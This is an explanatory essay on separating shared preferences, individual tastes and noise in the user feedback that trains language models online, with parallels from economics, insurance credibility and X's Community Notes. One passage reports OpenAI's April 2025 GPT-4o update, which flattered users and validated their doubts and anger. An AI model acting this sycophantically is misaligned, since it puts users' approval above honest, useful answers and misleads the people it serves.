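# Separating shared from individual preferences when models learn online from user feedback

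## What user feedback contains and why it has to be split

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. Paid annotators supply some of these judgements before release. Users supply others afterwards by rating an answer, choosing between two, or acting in ways that suggest their opinion, such as keeping or undoing an edit. When training continues during use, everyone shares one model but each piece of feedback comes from one person, so the developer has to work out how much of that feedback reflects what people in general want, how much reflects that user's taste, and how much is accidental.

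*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined a dataset to find out why annotators disagree. One question in it was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer went through a list of factors in 356 words. The other was 53 words long and began by calling the choice a matter of personal preference. If a chatbot gave the long answer and a user marked it down, the company could shorten answers for everybody, for only that user, or for nobody.

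When a user rejects a long answer, the click looks the same whatever the reason. The answer may have been too long for anyone. Some questions call for a short answer whoever asks them, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) builds a benchmark from such prompts, including simple factual questions and one-line technical requests. Or this user may prefer shorter answers than other people do. Zhang and colleagues class verbosity as a matter of response style, where personal taste drives the disagreement. The user may also have been in a hurry or hit the wrong button, and would accept the same answer tomorrow.

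Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found this problem in real conversations. In one, a user asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan. The study used a language model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and kept only the feedback that passed. This filter is sensible, but it either keeps a piece of feedback for everyone or discards it. A complaint about length may deserve to count a little for everyone and a lot for the person who made it, and splitting it that way requires numerical weights.

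### From choices to scores

User feedback is usually collected as preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a rater (an annotator or an ordinary user) preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries judged the answers of 21 language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma. The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

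To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the short necklace answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% chance that the rater picks the short one. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability the same, so we can learn only the differences between scores from pairwise choices.

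The formula also predicts that the lower-scoring answer will win 31 times in 100, but it doesn't explain why. One person who wavers can produce the same tally as two people with opposite tastes.

A reward model is trained on pairs like these to score new answers. It is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the starting version, and fits these scores to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

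In their standard form, both methods assume that all raters share one underlying preference, as Liu and colleagues state explicitly. The fitting step pools everyone's choices to estimate one value and ignores who made them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones. Their choices cancel out, so formal and casual answers get roughly equal scores and neither user gets the style they want.

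An uneven split is harder to notice. Suppose 70% of users favour the short answer by 2 points and 30% favour the long one by 2 points. Overall, users choose the short answer about 65% of the time, so a pooled model learns a gap of only about 0.63 points in its favour, although every user has a gap of 2 points in one direction or the other. Switching to DPO does not help, because it drops the explicit reward model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that doing so leaves open whose preferences count.

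### Learning from a fixed dataset and learning online

The pairs described so far could have come from a finished dataset, as in offline learning, where a developer gathers feedback, trains the model on it and stops. In online learning, the developer repeatedly updates the model while it is in use, using feedback on its recent outputs.

Researchers use "online" more loosely than this. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts RLHF as online even with a fixed reward model, because new scores arrive during training, and notes that other researchers call the same procedure offline. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that the related terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" instead describe whether the current model or some other source produced the answers in the training data. A system can therefore learn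 online while training on answers from an earlier version of itself.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the simplest form of the online loop. The current model writes two answers to a prompt, someone picks the better one, the pair joins the dataset, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. Working systems follow the same pattern with noisier signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code editor company Cursor releases a version of its coding model, turns users' reactions into rewards and retrains the model, repeating the cycle as often as every five hours. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tunes a small model each night on the day's attempts that a judge accepted, so the training affects the work that simulated users react to the next day.

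In the necklace example, suppose the company reads the complaint as a general wish and shortens answers for everybody. Users who liked long answers will no longer receive any to praise. Some will complain, but others will put up with the short answers or leave, so the incoming feedback will look more and more like agreement. An analyst with a fixed dataset can go back and divide the same evidence differently, but when a model learns online, a wrong division also changes which evidence arrives.

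Recommender systems researchers know this loop well. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models it as a cycle in which the system suggests items, people choose, and the system retrains on their choices. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) adds that a language model's outputs can influence the preferences that later training data record. Users might then come to prefer short answers partly because they have received nothing else.

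### Shared part, individual part and noise

The division itself takes one line. Write $y$ for what a piece of feedback expresses about an answer. For user $i$,

$$y = m + d_i + e$$

Here $m$ is the shared part of preference, which the model applies to every user. The individual part $d_i$ is user $i$'s stable departure from $m$, and the noise $e$ is whatever does not recur when the same user judges the same thing again. By convention, the individual parts average zero across users. Without this convention, adding a point to $m$ and subtracting a point from every $d_i$ would fit the data equally well.

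Suppose users score answers from 0 to 10, the system expects a 6 for the long necklace answer, and the user gives it a 3. Each way of handling the complaint corresponds to a different explanation for the three-point gap.

| What the 3 means | m | d | e | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in general find the answer too long | 3 | 0 | 0 | Shorten for everybody |
| This user likes short answers | 6 | −3 | 0 | Shorten for this user |
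| A bad moment or a slip | 6 | 0 | −3 | Change nothing |
| Some of each | 5.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Shorten slightly for everybody, more for this user |

Every row adds up to 3, so the developer cannot tell from a single rating which row is right. More data can settle this. When the same user rates similar answers again, the noise varies while the individual part stays the same. Other users' ratings of those answers all contain the shared part but not this user's taste. Until such data is available, the developer has to split the surprise among the components, using weights that depend on how much each one usually varies.

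The equation also applies to preference pairs. Let $y$ be how far a user favours the short answer over the long one at the moment of choosing, and suppose the dataset records only whether $y$ is positive or negative. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the result is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $m + d_i$. Suppose people on the whole favour the long answer, so $m = -0.5$, but this user's individual departure is $+1.3$. The sum is 0.8, so the user picks the short answer 69% of the time, as before. A user with no individual departure would pick it 38% of the time.

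*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores answers along a few learned directions. Each user's weights on those directions are the sum of a term shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves an ordinary reward model that is the same for every user.

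A preference expressed in one conversation may not be stable. A person may want brevity when rushed and detail in the next conversation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) therefore lets its estimate of how much length matters to PRISM participants vary both from person to person and from conversation to conversation. Otherwise, five complaints from one rushed conversation could be mistaken for evidence of a lasting trait.

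### A taste is different from a scoring habit

Some people rate everything low. This tendency is stable and individual, but it gives no reason to change the answers they receive, so it has to be removed from a raw rating before the rest counts as $y$.

Recommender systems have separated shared from individual preferences for years. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, use the example of Joe, a critical user who rates films 0.3 stars below average. If the average film gets 3.7 stars and *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, the best first guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. If he gives it 3, only the 0.9 difference can reflect taste or noise. Their model captures taste with a separate term for the match between user and film.

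*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model, a method from psychometrics, to ratings of hate speech. The model estimates a score for each comment and a separate severity for each rater. Raters differ in spread as well as level, since some use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. Chen and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each participant's ratings by how widely that person's scores typically vary within a conversation.

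Preference pairs cancel out a user's overall rating level. If Joe scores both answers 0.3 lower, the difference between them stays the same. A taste for brevity does change the difference, because it raises the shorter answer relative to the longer one. A single thumbs-down has no second answer to compare it with, so to correct for the user's level, the developer needs to know how often that user presses the button.

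Other distortions survive the subtraction because nearly everyone shares them. Kongsilp describes users who politely thank an assistant for a failed attempt. Averaging does not remove this politeness as it removes noise, because the politeness recurs. If most users behave this way, it ends up in $m$ as apparent approval of failure. *WildReward* (2026), which grades users' replies in real conversations from rejection to satisfaction, drops ambiguous replies that still carry no clear signal after further checks. This protects against vague reactions, but not against warm thanks for a bad answer, which looks like clear approval. The equation only divides the developer's interpretation of the feedback, so it cannot correct a misreading.

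### Leakage and lag

Dividing feedback wrongly causes two errors. The first, leakage, occurs when individual taste or noise gets into the shared part. For example, a small group of users who give a lot of feedback and dislike long answers can shorten everyone's answers, which harms all the other users, including those who never rated anything.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which raw user feedback helped change a model for everyone. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, with an added reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early view was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal. It thought user feedback had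 probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because feedback can favour agreeable answers. Users who had never rated a response also got the flattering model, though this was not a pure case of leakage, since a liking for agreement may be common.

The opposite failure is lag, where what people in general want changes but the shared part stays where it was. Suppose most users come to prefer shorter answers over a year, and the system treats each complaint as a personal taste. Long-standing users will be fairly well served, because their individual parts absorb the change. New users are affected most, because they have no history and get the old long answers. One symptom of lag is that the individual parts stop averaging zero and all drift in the same direction.

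Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. Making the shared part hard to change prevents the vocal minority from shifting it, but also delays its response to real changes in shared preferences. Noise in a user's individual part harms only that user, whose chatbot overreacts to a single bad afternoon.

### Where the individual part is kept

The individual part also has to be stored somewhere. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the options, which include adding user information to the prompt, retrieving it from an external memory, and fine-tuning.

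Fine-tuning stores the individual part in model weights. Instead of training a whole model per user, *Aplaud* (2026) gives each user a small set of extra low-rank parameters, so a few numbers generate a much larger adjustment. Another option is an embedding, a block of numbers that describes the user and goes into an otherwise unchanged model. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa et al., 2026) keeps a compact matrix for each user, which a network shared by all users converts into extra input for the language model.

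A text memory stores individual preferences in words. *Tailored to you* (2026) puts a summary of the user's past conversations in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, along with a request to tailor the replies. The survey instructions in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) show that ChatGPT's memory consists of entries that a user can read, copy and delete.

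How $d_i$ is stored affects what can be done with it later. Weights and embeddings are numbers, so a developer can pull them towards the population average when a user has given little feedback. But they depend on the shared part of the model, and after a large update to it they may no longer represent the same preferences. A written note such as "prefers short answers" remains usable after such an update, and the user can correct it. However, it does not record how strong the preference is, or whether it is based on forty ratings or one complaint.

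## How much of a surprise to credit to everyone

A developer should divide a surprise between the shared part, the user's taste and noise according to how much each usually varies. If tastes differ widely while general opinion hardly changes, an unexpected complaint probably reflects the user's taste. Statisticians call this signal extraction, and its best-known use in economics concerns a producer who sees a single price.

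### One price with two explanations

*Expectations and the Neutrality of Money* (Lucas, 1972) tries to explain why issuing more money seems to raise output for a while, even though nobody would be richer or have a reason to work more if every price and wage doubled. In Lucas's model, which economists now call the island model, people trade in two separate markets with no communication between them.

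A producer sees only the local price. A high price may mean that few other producers came to that market, in which case extra work pays. It may also mean that the government has issued more money, in which case the producer's earnings will buy less and extra work gains nothing. If only the money supply varied, producers would recognise every price rise as general and output would stay the same. If the money supply never changed, they would treat every price rise as local and work more. Since both vary, producers treat each price rise as partly local and work somewhat more, so new money raises output even though everyone behaves sensibly.

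In 1973 Lucas, in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs*, reduced this hedge to a fraction. Suppose the general price level varies around its expected value with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and each market's own price varies around the general level with variance $\sigma_z^2$. The producer's best estimate is then

$$\text{general rise} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_z^2}\,(\text{price seen} - \text{price expected})$$

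If local variance is four times general variance, the general share of a surprise is one fifth. A producer whose price is 5% above expectation should attribute 1% to a general rise and 4% to local demand, and raise output only in response to the 4%.

This predicts that producers will respond less where general prices are more volatile. Lucas checked the prediction on annual data from eighteen countries between 1951 and 1967. In the United States, where prices were stable, an extra 1% of total spending was associated with 0.91% more output in the same year. In Argentina, where prices were volatile, the figure was 0.01%. Figures for the sixteen stable countries ranged from 0.29% to 0.91%, and the figure for Paraguay, the other volatile country, was 0.02%. Lucas conceded that the sample amounts to only two points, so it supports the direction of the effect better than the exact formula.

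### What carries over to user feedback

In the analogy, each user is an island. A change in what people in general want corresponds to a rise in the general price level, and one user's taste corresponds to a local price. A developer who updates a model after one person's complaint is like the producer, and the right response likewise depends on how much tastes vary from user to user.

Lucas's producers read their price without error, but users misclick and have bad afternoons, which makes feedback harder to interpret. Lucas noted a parallel with Milton Friedman's theory of consumption, which addresses this part of the problem. In Friedman's theory, how much households respond to a change in income depends on how much of the usual variation in income is permanent and how much is temporary. Feedback similarly mixes a user's tastes, which are the permanent part, with temporary effects such as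 a bad afternoon.

The analogy breaks down because Lucas's producer sees only one island, while a platform sees many users at once. Lucas noted that merging the two markets, if it cost nothing, would give better results. *A Simple, Microfounded Lucas Island Model*, a teaching version of the model, makes the same point by giving households mobile phones. Once they can learn the price on the other island, the confusion disappears, and the paper concludes that such information gaps are rather implausible in modern economies. This is a serious objection to the model as an account of business cycles, but it is good news for a platform, which can easily compare its users.

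### Deriving the weights

The surprise $s$ is the feedback minus the system's prediction. For a user with no history, it has three sources: the error in the current estimate of $m$, with variance $P$; the user's individual part $d$, with variance $\sigma_d^2$; and the noise $e$, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. We assume all three have mean zero and are independent.

The developer moves the estimate of $m$ by some fraction $w$ of the surprise. Engineers call this fraction the gain. After the move, the expected squared error in the estimate is

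$$(1-w)^2P + w^2(\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2)$$

The first term is the cost of lag, which shrinks as $w$ rises towards 1, and the second is the cost of leakage, which grows with $w$. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives the best compromise:

$$w=\frac{P}{P+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

The same argument gives the fractions for the individual part and the noise, with $\sigma_d^2$ or $\sigma_e^2$ in the numerator. Each cause gets credit in proportion to its variance, and the three fractions add up to one. If all three variables follow normal distributions, no other rule has a lower expected squared error, because the mean of the shared error given $s$ is then exactly $ws$.

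Suppose $P=1$, $\sigma_d^2=4$ and $\sigma_e^2=5$. The surprise from one user's rating is then 10% shared, 40% individual and 50% noise. In the necklace example, the system predicted a 6 for the long answer and the user gave it a 3. The shared estimate falls by 0.3, the user's individual part becomes −1.2, and the system treats the other 1.5 points as noise. It now predicts 5.7 for people in general and 4.5 for this user.

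A reward model with thousands of parameters requires a similar choice. Eldagla and colleagues put one penalty on the size of the shared weights and a separate one on each user's deviation from them. A heavier penalty has the same effect as assuming a smaller variance.

### Nine users, or one user nine times

Now suppose $n$ users give $k$ ratings each, all of similar answers. Averaging the surprises leaves the shared error as it was. Individual tastes cancel as the number of users grows, and noise cancels as the number of ratings grows, so the gain on the average surprise becomes

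$$w=\frac{P}{P+\sigma_d^2/n+\sigma_e^2/(nk)}$$

With the same variances as before, the formula gives these gains, next to those of a system that treats every rating as if it came from a different person:

| Ratings received | Correct gain | Gain if the system ignores identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9, from 9 users | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 81, from 81 users | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 81, from 9 users | 0.66 | 0.90 |
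| 9, from 1 user | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 81, from 1 user | 0.198 | 0.90 |

The gain never exceeds 0.20, however many times one user repeats a rating. Repetition removes the noise, so the developer eventually learns this user's total preference precisely but still can't tell how much of it other people share. Lucas's producer is in the same position, and the fraction there is also one fifth.

A system that ignores who gave each rating overfits to one rater, giving the nine ratings a gain of 0.50. If one user gives nine long answers a 3 where the system expected a 6, the predicted score for everyone drops to 4.5, when it should drop only to 5.46. The expected squared error in the shared estimate rises from 1 to about 1.4, so discarding the ratings would have been better. With 81 ratings from the same person, the error rises to 3.3. More data makes the shared estimate worse because the system gives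 more weight to one person's taste as if everyone shared it.

The correct split makes predictions for the persistent user only slightly less accurate. After nine ratings, 0.72 of the average surprise goes to the individual part, so the prediction for this user is 3.3, close to the 3 they keep giving.

A developer learns about as much about the shared part of preferences from nine ratings by one user as from single ratings by two users. Repeated judgements by language models similarly add little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

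### Why a correct learner can still be slow

Suppose everyone's liking for long answers falls by one point. Each user's feedback will then average one point below the prediction. After feedback from nine users, a learner with the correct gain lowers its shared estimate by only half a point, because the same feedback could have come from nine people who happen to like short answers.

More varied tastes make this worse. With an individual variance of 40 instead of 4, the gain from nine users drops to 0.17 and the gain from 81 users to 0.64. Reaching 0.90 takes 405 users. These low gains are correct, because larger ones would do more harm than good on average. Later rounds of feedback can close the gap if preferences don't change again first.

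*Imperfect Information and Hidden Dynamics* (Levine, Pearlman and colleagues, 2023) works out the same effect for a whole economy. In its model, households see their own local wage and one economy-wide figure, the return on capital. As local differences become extreme, households can learn essentially nothing about general productivity from their local wage. Even when local variance only equals general variance, which Levine and colleagues consider low for real economies, consumption responds noticeably less to a productivity change than it would if households could see everything.

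A platform can pool evidence across its users, which households in such an economy can't do. It loses that advantage if it trains a separate learner for each user and never compares them. Each learner would credit a tenth of the first surprise to a general change and four tenths to its own user's taste. Averaging the learners afterwards wouldn't help, because their errors about the change all go in the same direction. The same happens in Lucas's equations, where local price differences cancel across markets but the producers' shared mistake remains in total output.

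### The same formula in insurance

Insurers reached this formula decades before Lucas. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney considers how to use the average for all machine shops and one shop's own accident record to set what that shop pays for insurance against injuries to its workers. Whitney reasoned that if machine shops are much alike, an unusual record is probably luck, and if they differ a lot, it probably reflects a real difference in danger. Whitney derived a weight for the shop's own record equal to the number of accidents expected there, divided by that number plus a constant $K$. Insurers call this weight credibility.

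Whitney's argument assumed normal distributions. Half a century later Bühlmann, in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, showed that the assumption was unnecessary. For a customer with $n$ years of records, the best weight among all straight-line rules is

$$\frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k=\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_d^2}$$

whatever the shape of the distributions. Here $\sigma_e^2$ is the average year-to-year variance of one customer's claims, and $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between customers. With the variances from the feedback example, $k$ is 1.25. If the shared part were already known, a user's own average would count for 0.44 after one rating and 0.88 after nine when predicting that user, with the rest of the weight on the population.

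The number $n$ can be a weight instead of a plain count. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (2025) uses a case weight in the formula to measure how much information an observation contains, so a considered written review could count for more than a click.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the same ratio to 1,394 people who scored language models' answers in PRISM. The weight is the variance between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the uncertainty of the rater's own estimate. The method estimates how each person uses the 0–100 scale, so it corrects for scoring habits but not for differences in taste.

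### When the variances are wrong

Lucas assumed that producers know the variances. Insurers had to choose theirs. Whitney's committee set $K$ by judgement, and Bühlmann noted that nobody had yet worked on estimating the two variances from data. Platforms also have to estimate them.

Small mistakes in the gain barely increase the expected squared error, because the error is nearly flat around the best gain. Raj makes this argument for his rater weights. In the feedback example, a developer who hears from nine users and takes the individual variance to be 6 instead of 4 uses a gain of 0.45 instead of 0.50, which raises the expected squared error by 1%.

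Large mistakes in the assumed variance do matter, and whether it is worse to guess too high or too low depends on how many users have responded. Suppose the combined variance of taste and noise is 9, but the developer assumes it is 1 or 81. The table gives the expected squared error in the shared estimate, which would be 1 if the developer ignored the feedback.

| Assumed variance | 1 user | 81 users |
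|---|---|---|
| 1 (too trusting) | 2.50 | 0.11 |
| 9 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 81 (too cautious) | 0.98 | 0.28 |

Trusting raters too much is by far the worse mistake when a feature is rarely used and only a few people have rated it, but too much caution nearly triples the error for a feature that many people rate.

### When tastes come in camps

Bühlmann's proof holds for any distribution, but it establishes the best rule only among linear ones, which respond twice as much to a surprise twice as large. For some populations, a nonlinear rule does much better.

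Suppose one user in ten hates long answers and scores them 6 points below average, while the other nine score them two thirds of a point above average. The individual variance is still 4, so the straight-line rule still gives a gain of 0.10. It lowers the shared estimate by 0.3 after a 3-point complaint and by 0.6 after a 6-point complaint. If the shared error and the noise are normal, as before, the full calculation lowers it by 0.46 and 0.20 instead, so the larger complaint should move the shared estimate less. A 6-point complaint has an 82% chance of coming from someone in the minority, whose dislike of long answers fully explains it. A 3-point complaint more likely comes from the majority, and a general change is one possible explanation.

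Lucas found the same reversal in his model. In a footnote example, the money supply either stays the same or grows by 5%, and a market gets either half or one and a half times its usual number of producers. If the ratio that producers infer from the price falls from 2.0 to 0.7, the money supply must have grown, although a lower ratio would ordinarily suggest less money. Lucas had to add a condition on the distributions to rule out such cases.

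### When users are not independent

The table of gains assumes that different users' tastes and noise are unrelated, so it gives 81 users a gain of 0.90. Suppose instead that their departures from the shared part have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because many of them read the same websites. The 81 users then provide only as much information as nine independent users, and the correct gain is 0.50. With that correlation, the gain would stay below 0.53 however many users there were.

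The formula behind this comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones, with limits that tend to be remarkably low. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two sources' errors, $n$ sources are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

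independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to people comparing language models' answers and concludes that some levels of precision are out of reach however many judgements a developer buys.

Experts' forecasts can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. They attribute such agreement largely to experts relying on the same or related information. But forecasts also agree when they are all close to the truth, so 0.60 probably overstates the correlation between errors. Likewise, users can agree because of the shared preferences the developer is looking for, and agreement does harm only when it is in their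 departures from those preferences.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the people who train language models often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions, but that nobody has directly measured how strongly this correlates their departures. It also distinguishes bias in the average from a loss of precision. If working conditions push many raters' choices the same way, the average shifts, and hiring more raters under those conditions does not correct it. Correlation between raters also makes the average less precise than their number suggests.

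Replacing people with AI judges probably makes the problem worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models of the same kind could not raise that above about 2.6. Panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

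An organised campaign is an extreme case. If a forum post persuades eighty people to mark down long answers, their ratings count for little more than eighty ratings from one person. Checking user identities doesn't catch this, because the eighty accounts belong to different people. Whitney's committee faced a similar problem with disasters that injure many workers at once, and excluded catastrophic losses above a certain point from the calculation.

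Feedback prompted by a shared news event is harder to classify. After a widely reported chatbot error, many users may want more warnings in their answers. Because they influence one another or react to the same story, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent users would. But they do want the warnings, and users in general may want them too for a while. Whether the shared part should adopt this preference depends on how long it lasts, which one day's feedback can't show.

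## Deciding what counts as shared and what may differ by user

So far the shared part $m$ has been the average of everyone's preferences, because we required the individual parts to average to zero. A developer could instead define "shared" as what most users prefer, what opposed groups both accept, or what the developer fixes for everyone regardless of feedback.

These meanings can lead to different answers. Suppose ten users rate two answers from 0 to 10. Six users give answer A a 7 and four give it a 2, while all ten give answer B a 5.5. A would win a vote by six to four, but B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.0, and is acceptable to both groups. The developer might still reject B, for example because it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine.

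The choice of shared score also determines which users look unusual, even though their ratings stay the same. If the shared score for A is the mean, its six supporters have individual parts of +2 and its four critics have individual parts of −3. If the shared score is the one that most users give, the supporters' individual parts are 0 and the critics' are −5.

### What a pooled reward model learns

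Developers who train a reward model on everyone's comparisons often don't choose among these meanings, but the fitting method commits them to one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the rater's identity or income. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they win against the others on average.

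The reason lies in how the fit works. If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison, fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The left side grows with $r_a$, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

With only two answers, Borda count is the same as majority rule. If users always pick the answer they rate higher, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and the model scores A 0.41 points higher. A's supporters rate a third answer, C, at 5, and A's critics rate it at 4.

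| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now scores about 0.3 points above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either and nobody likes C best. In online learning, the current model writes the answers that users compare, so its habits influence which answer counts as the shared preference.

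Users can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's six supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for rewarding this.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point from seeing it mentioned and 20% gain ten points. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but four out of five comparisons favour the answer without the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

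Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by how much people value them on average, even with unlimited data. The ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average under some conditions, for instance if people's departures from the average follow the same normal distribution for every answer. Counting how strongly people feel is not always better, because it can let a small group with extreme preferences decide for everyone.

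Their partial remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. Ranking replies by the bottom of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This ranking comes closer to what opposed groups both accept, because one very low score is enough to give an answer a low rank.

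### Agreement across viewpoints in Community Notes

The social media company X uses agreement across groups to decide which Community Notes everyone sees. Users write these short notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X displays a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the feature's original name, explains how the algorithm separates broad approval from one-sided approval.

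A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is, and the note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful the note seems after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The algorithm infers these positions from who agreed with whom in the past, without any information about anyone's politics.

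In the notation used so far, $\mu + i_n$ is the shared part, $f_u f_n$ is the individual part, and $i_u$ is the user's scoring habit. The prediction error contains the noise.

The algorithm estimates all these values together by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values (regularization). The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. When a factor and an intercept could explain the same ratings, using the factor therefore adds less to the penalty.

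A small example shows the effect. Suppose ten raters would each give a typical note 0.5, and they belong to two camps with factors of +1 and −1. Holding the raters' values fixed and fitting one note at a time gives these results:

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each camp, all helpful | 100% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Ten from one camp, all helpful | 100% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
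| Nine helpful from one camp, one unhelpful from the other | 90% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

X's earlier rule accepted any note that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so all three notes would have passed. The new algorithm requires a note intercept of at least 0.40, and only the note with support from both camps reaches it. When all ten raters come from one camp, their ratings are equally consistent with a good note and a partisan one, and the penalties cause the model to attribute five sixths of the approval to the factor.

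The note intercept reflects the rating the model predicts for someone midway between the camps. If answer A's supporters and critics had factors of +1 and −1, its neutral score would be 4.5, halfway between 7 and 2, regardless of how many people were on each side. A midpoint alone doesn't prove agreement, because one side's enthusiasm can offset the other's dislike, but the high threshold rules this out. In the ten-rater example, an intercept of 0.40 means a neutral rating of 0.9, and since no rating can exceed 1, each camp must average at least 0.8.

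The algorithm marks a note as unhelpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and a note between the two thresholds needs more ratings. It also ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. After a first fit, it removes raters who matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, applies further filters to note writers, and fits again. In the original data, these filters removed about half of all raters.

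X has since added models for particular topics and groups, and a rule that holds back notes whose own factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). Each model still represents viewpoint with one number. Meta now runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, the feature is fully available only in the United States and is being tested in sixteen Latin American countries.

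### How well the rule works

Wojcik and colleagues, all then employed by Twitter (now X), tested the notes in surveys of its users. People who saw a note chosen by the new kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. However, the team had used the same survey to pick the best algorithm, and picking a winner this way tends to exaggerate its lead. In a later survey, the reduction for the new algorithm's notes was 26%, but that survey included no notes chosen by the 84% rule for comparison.

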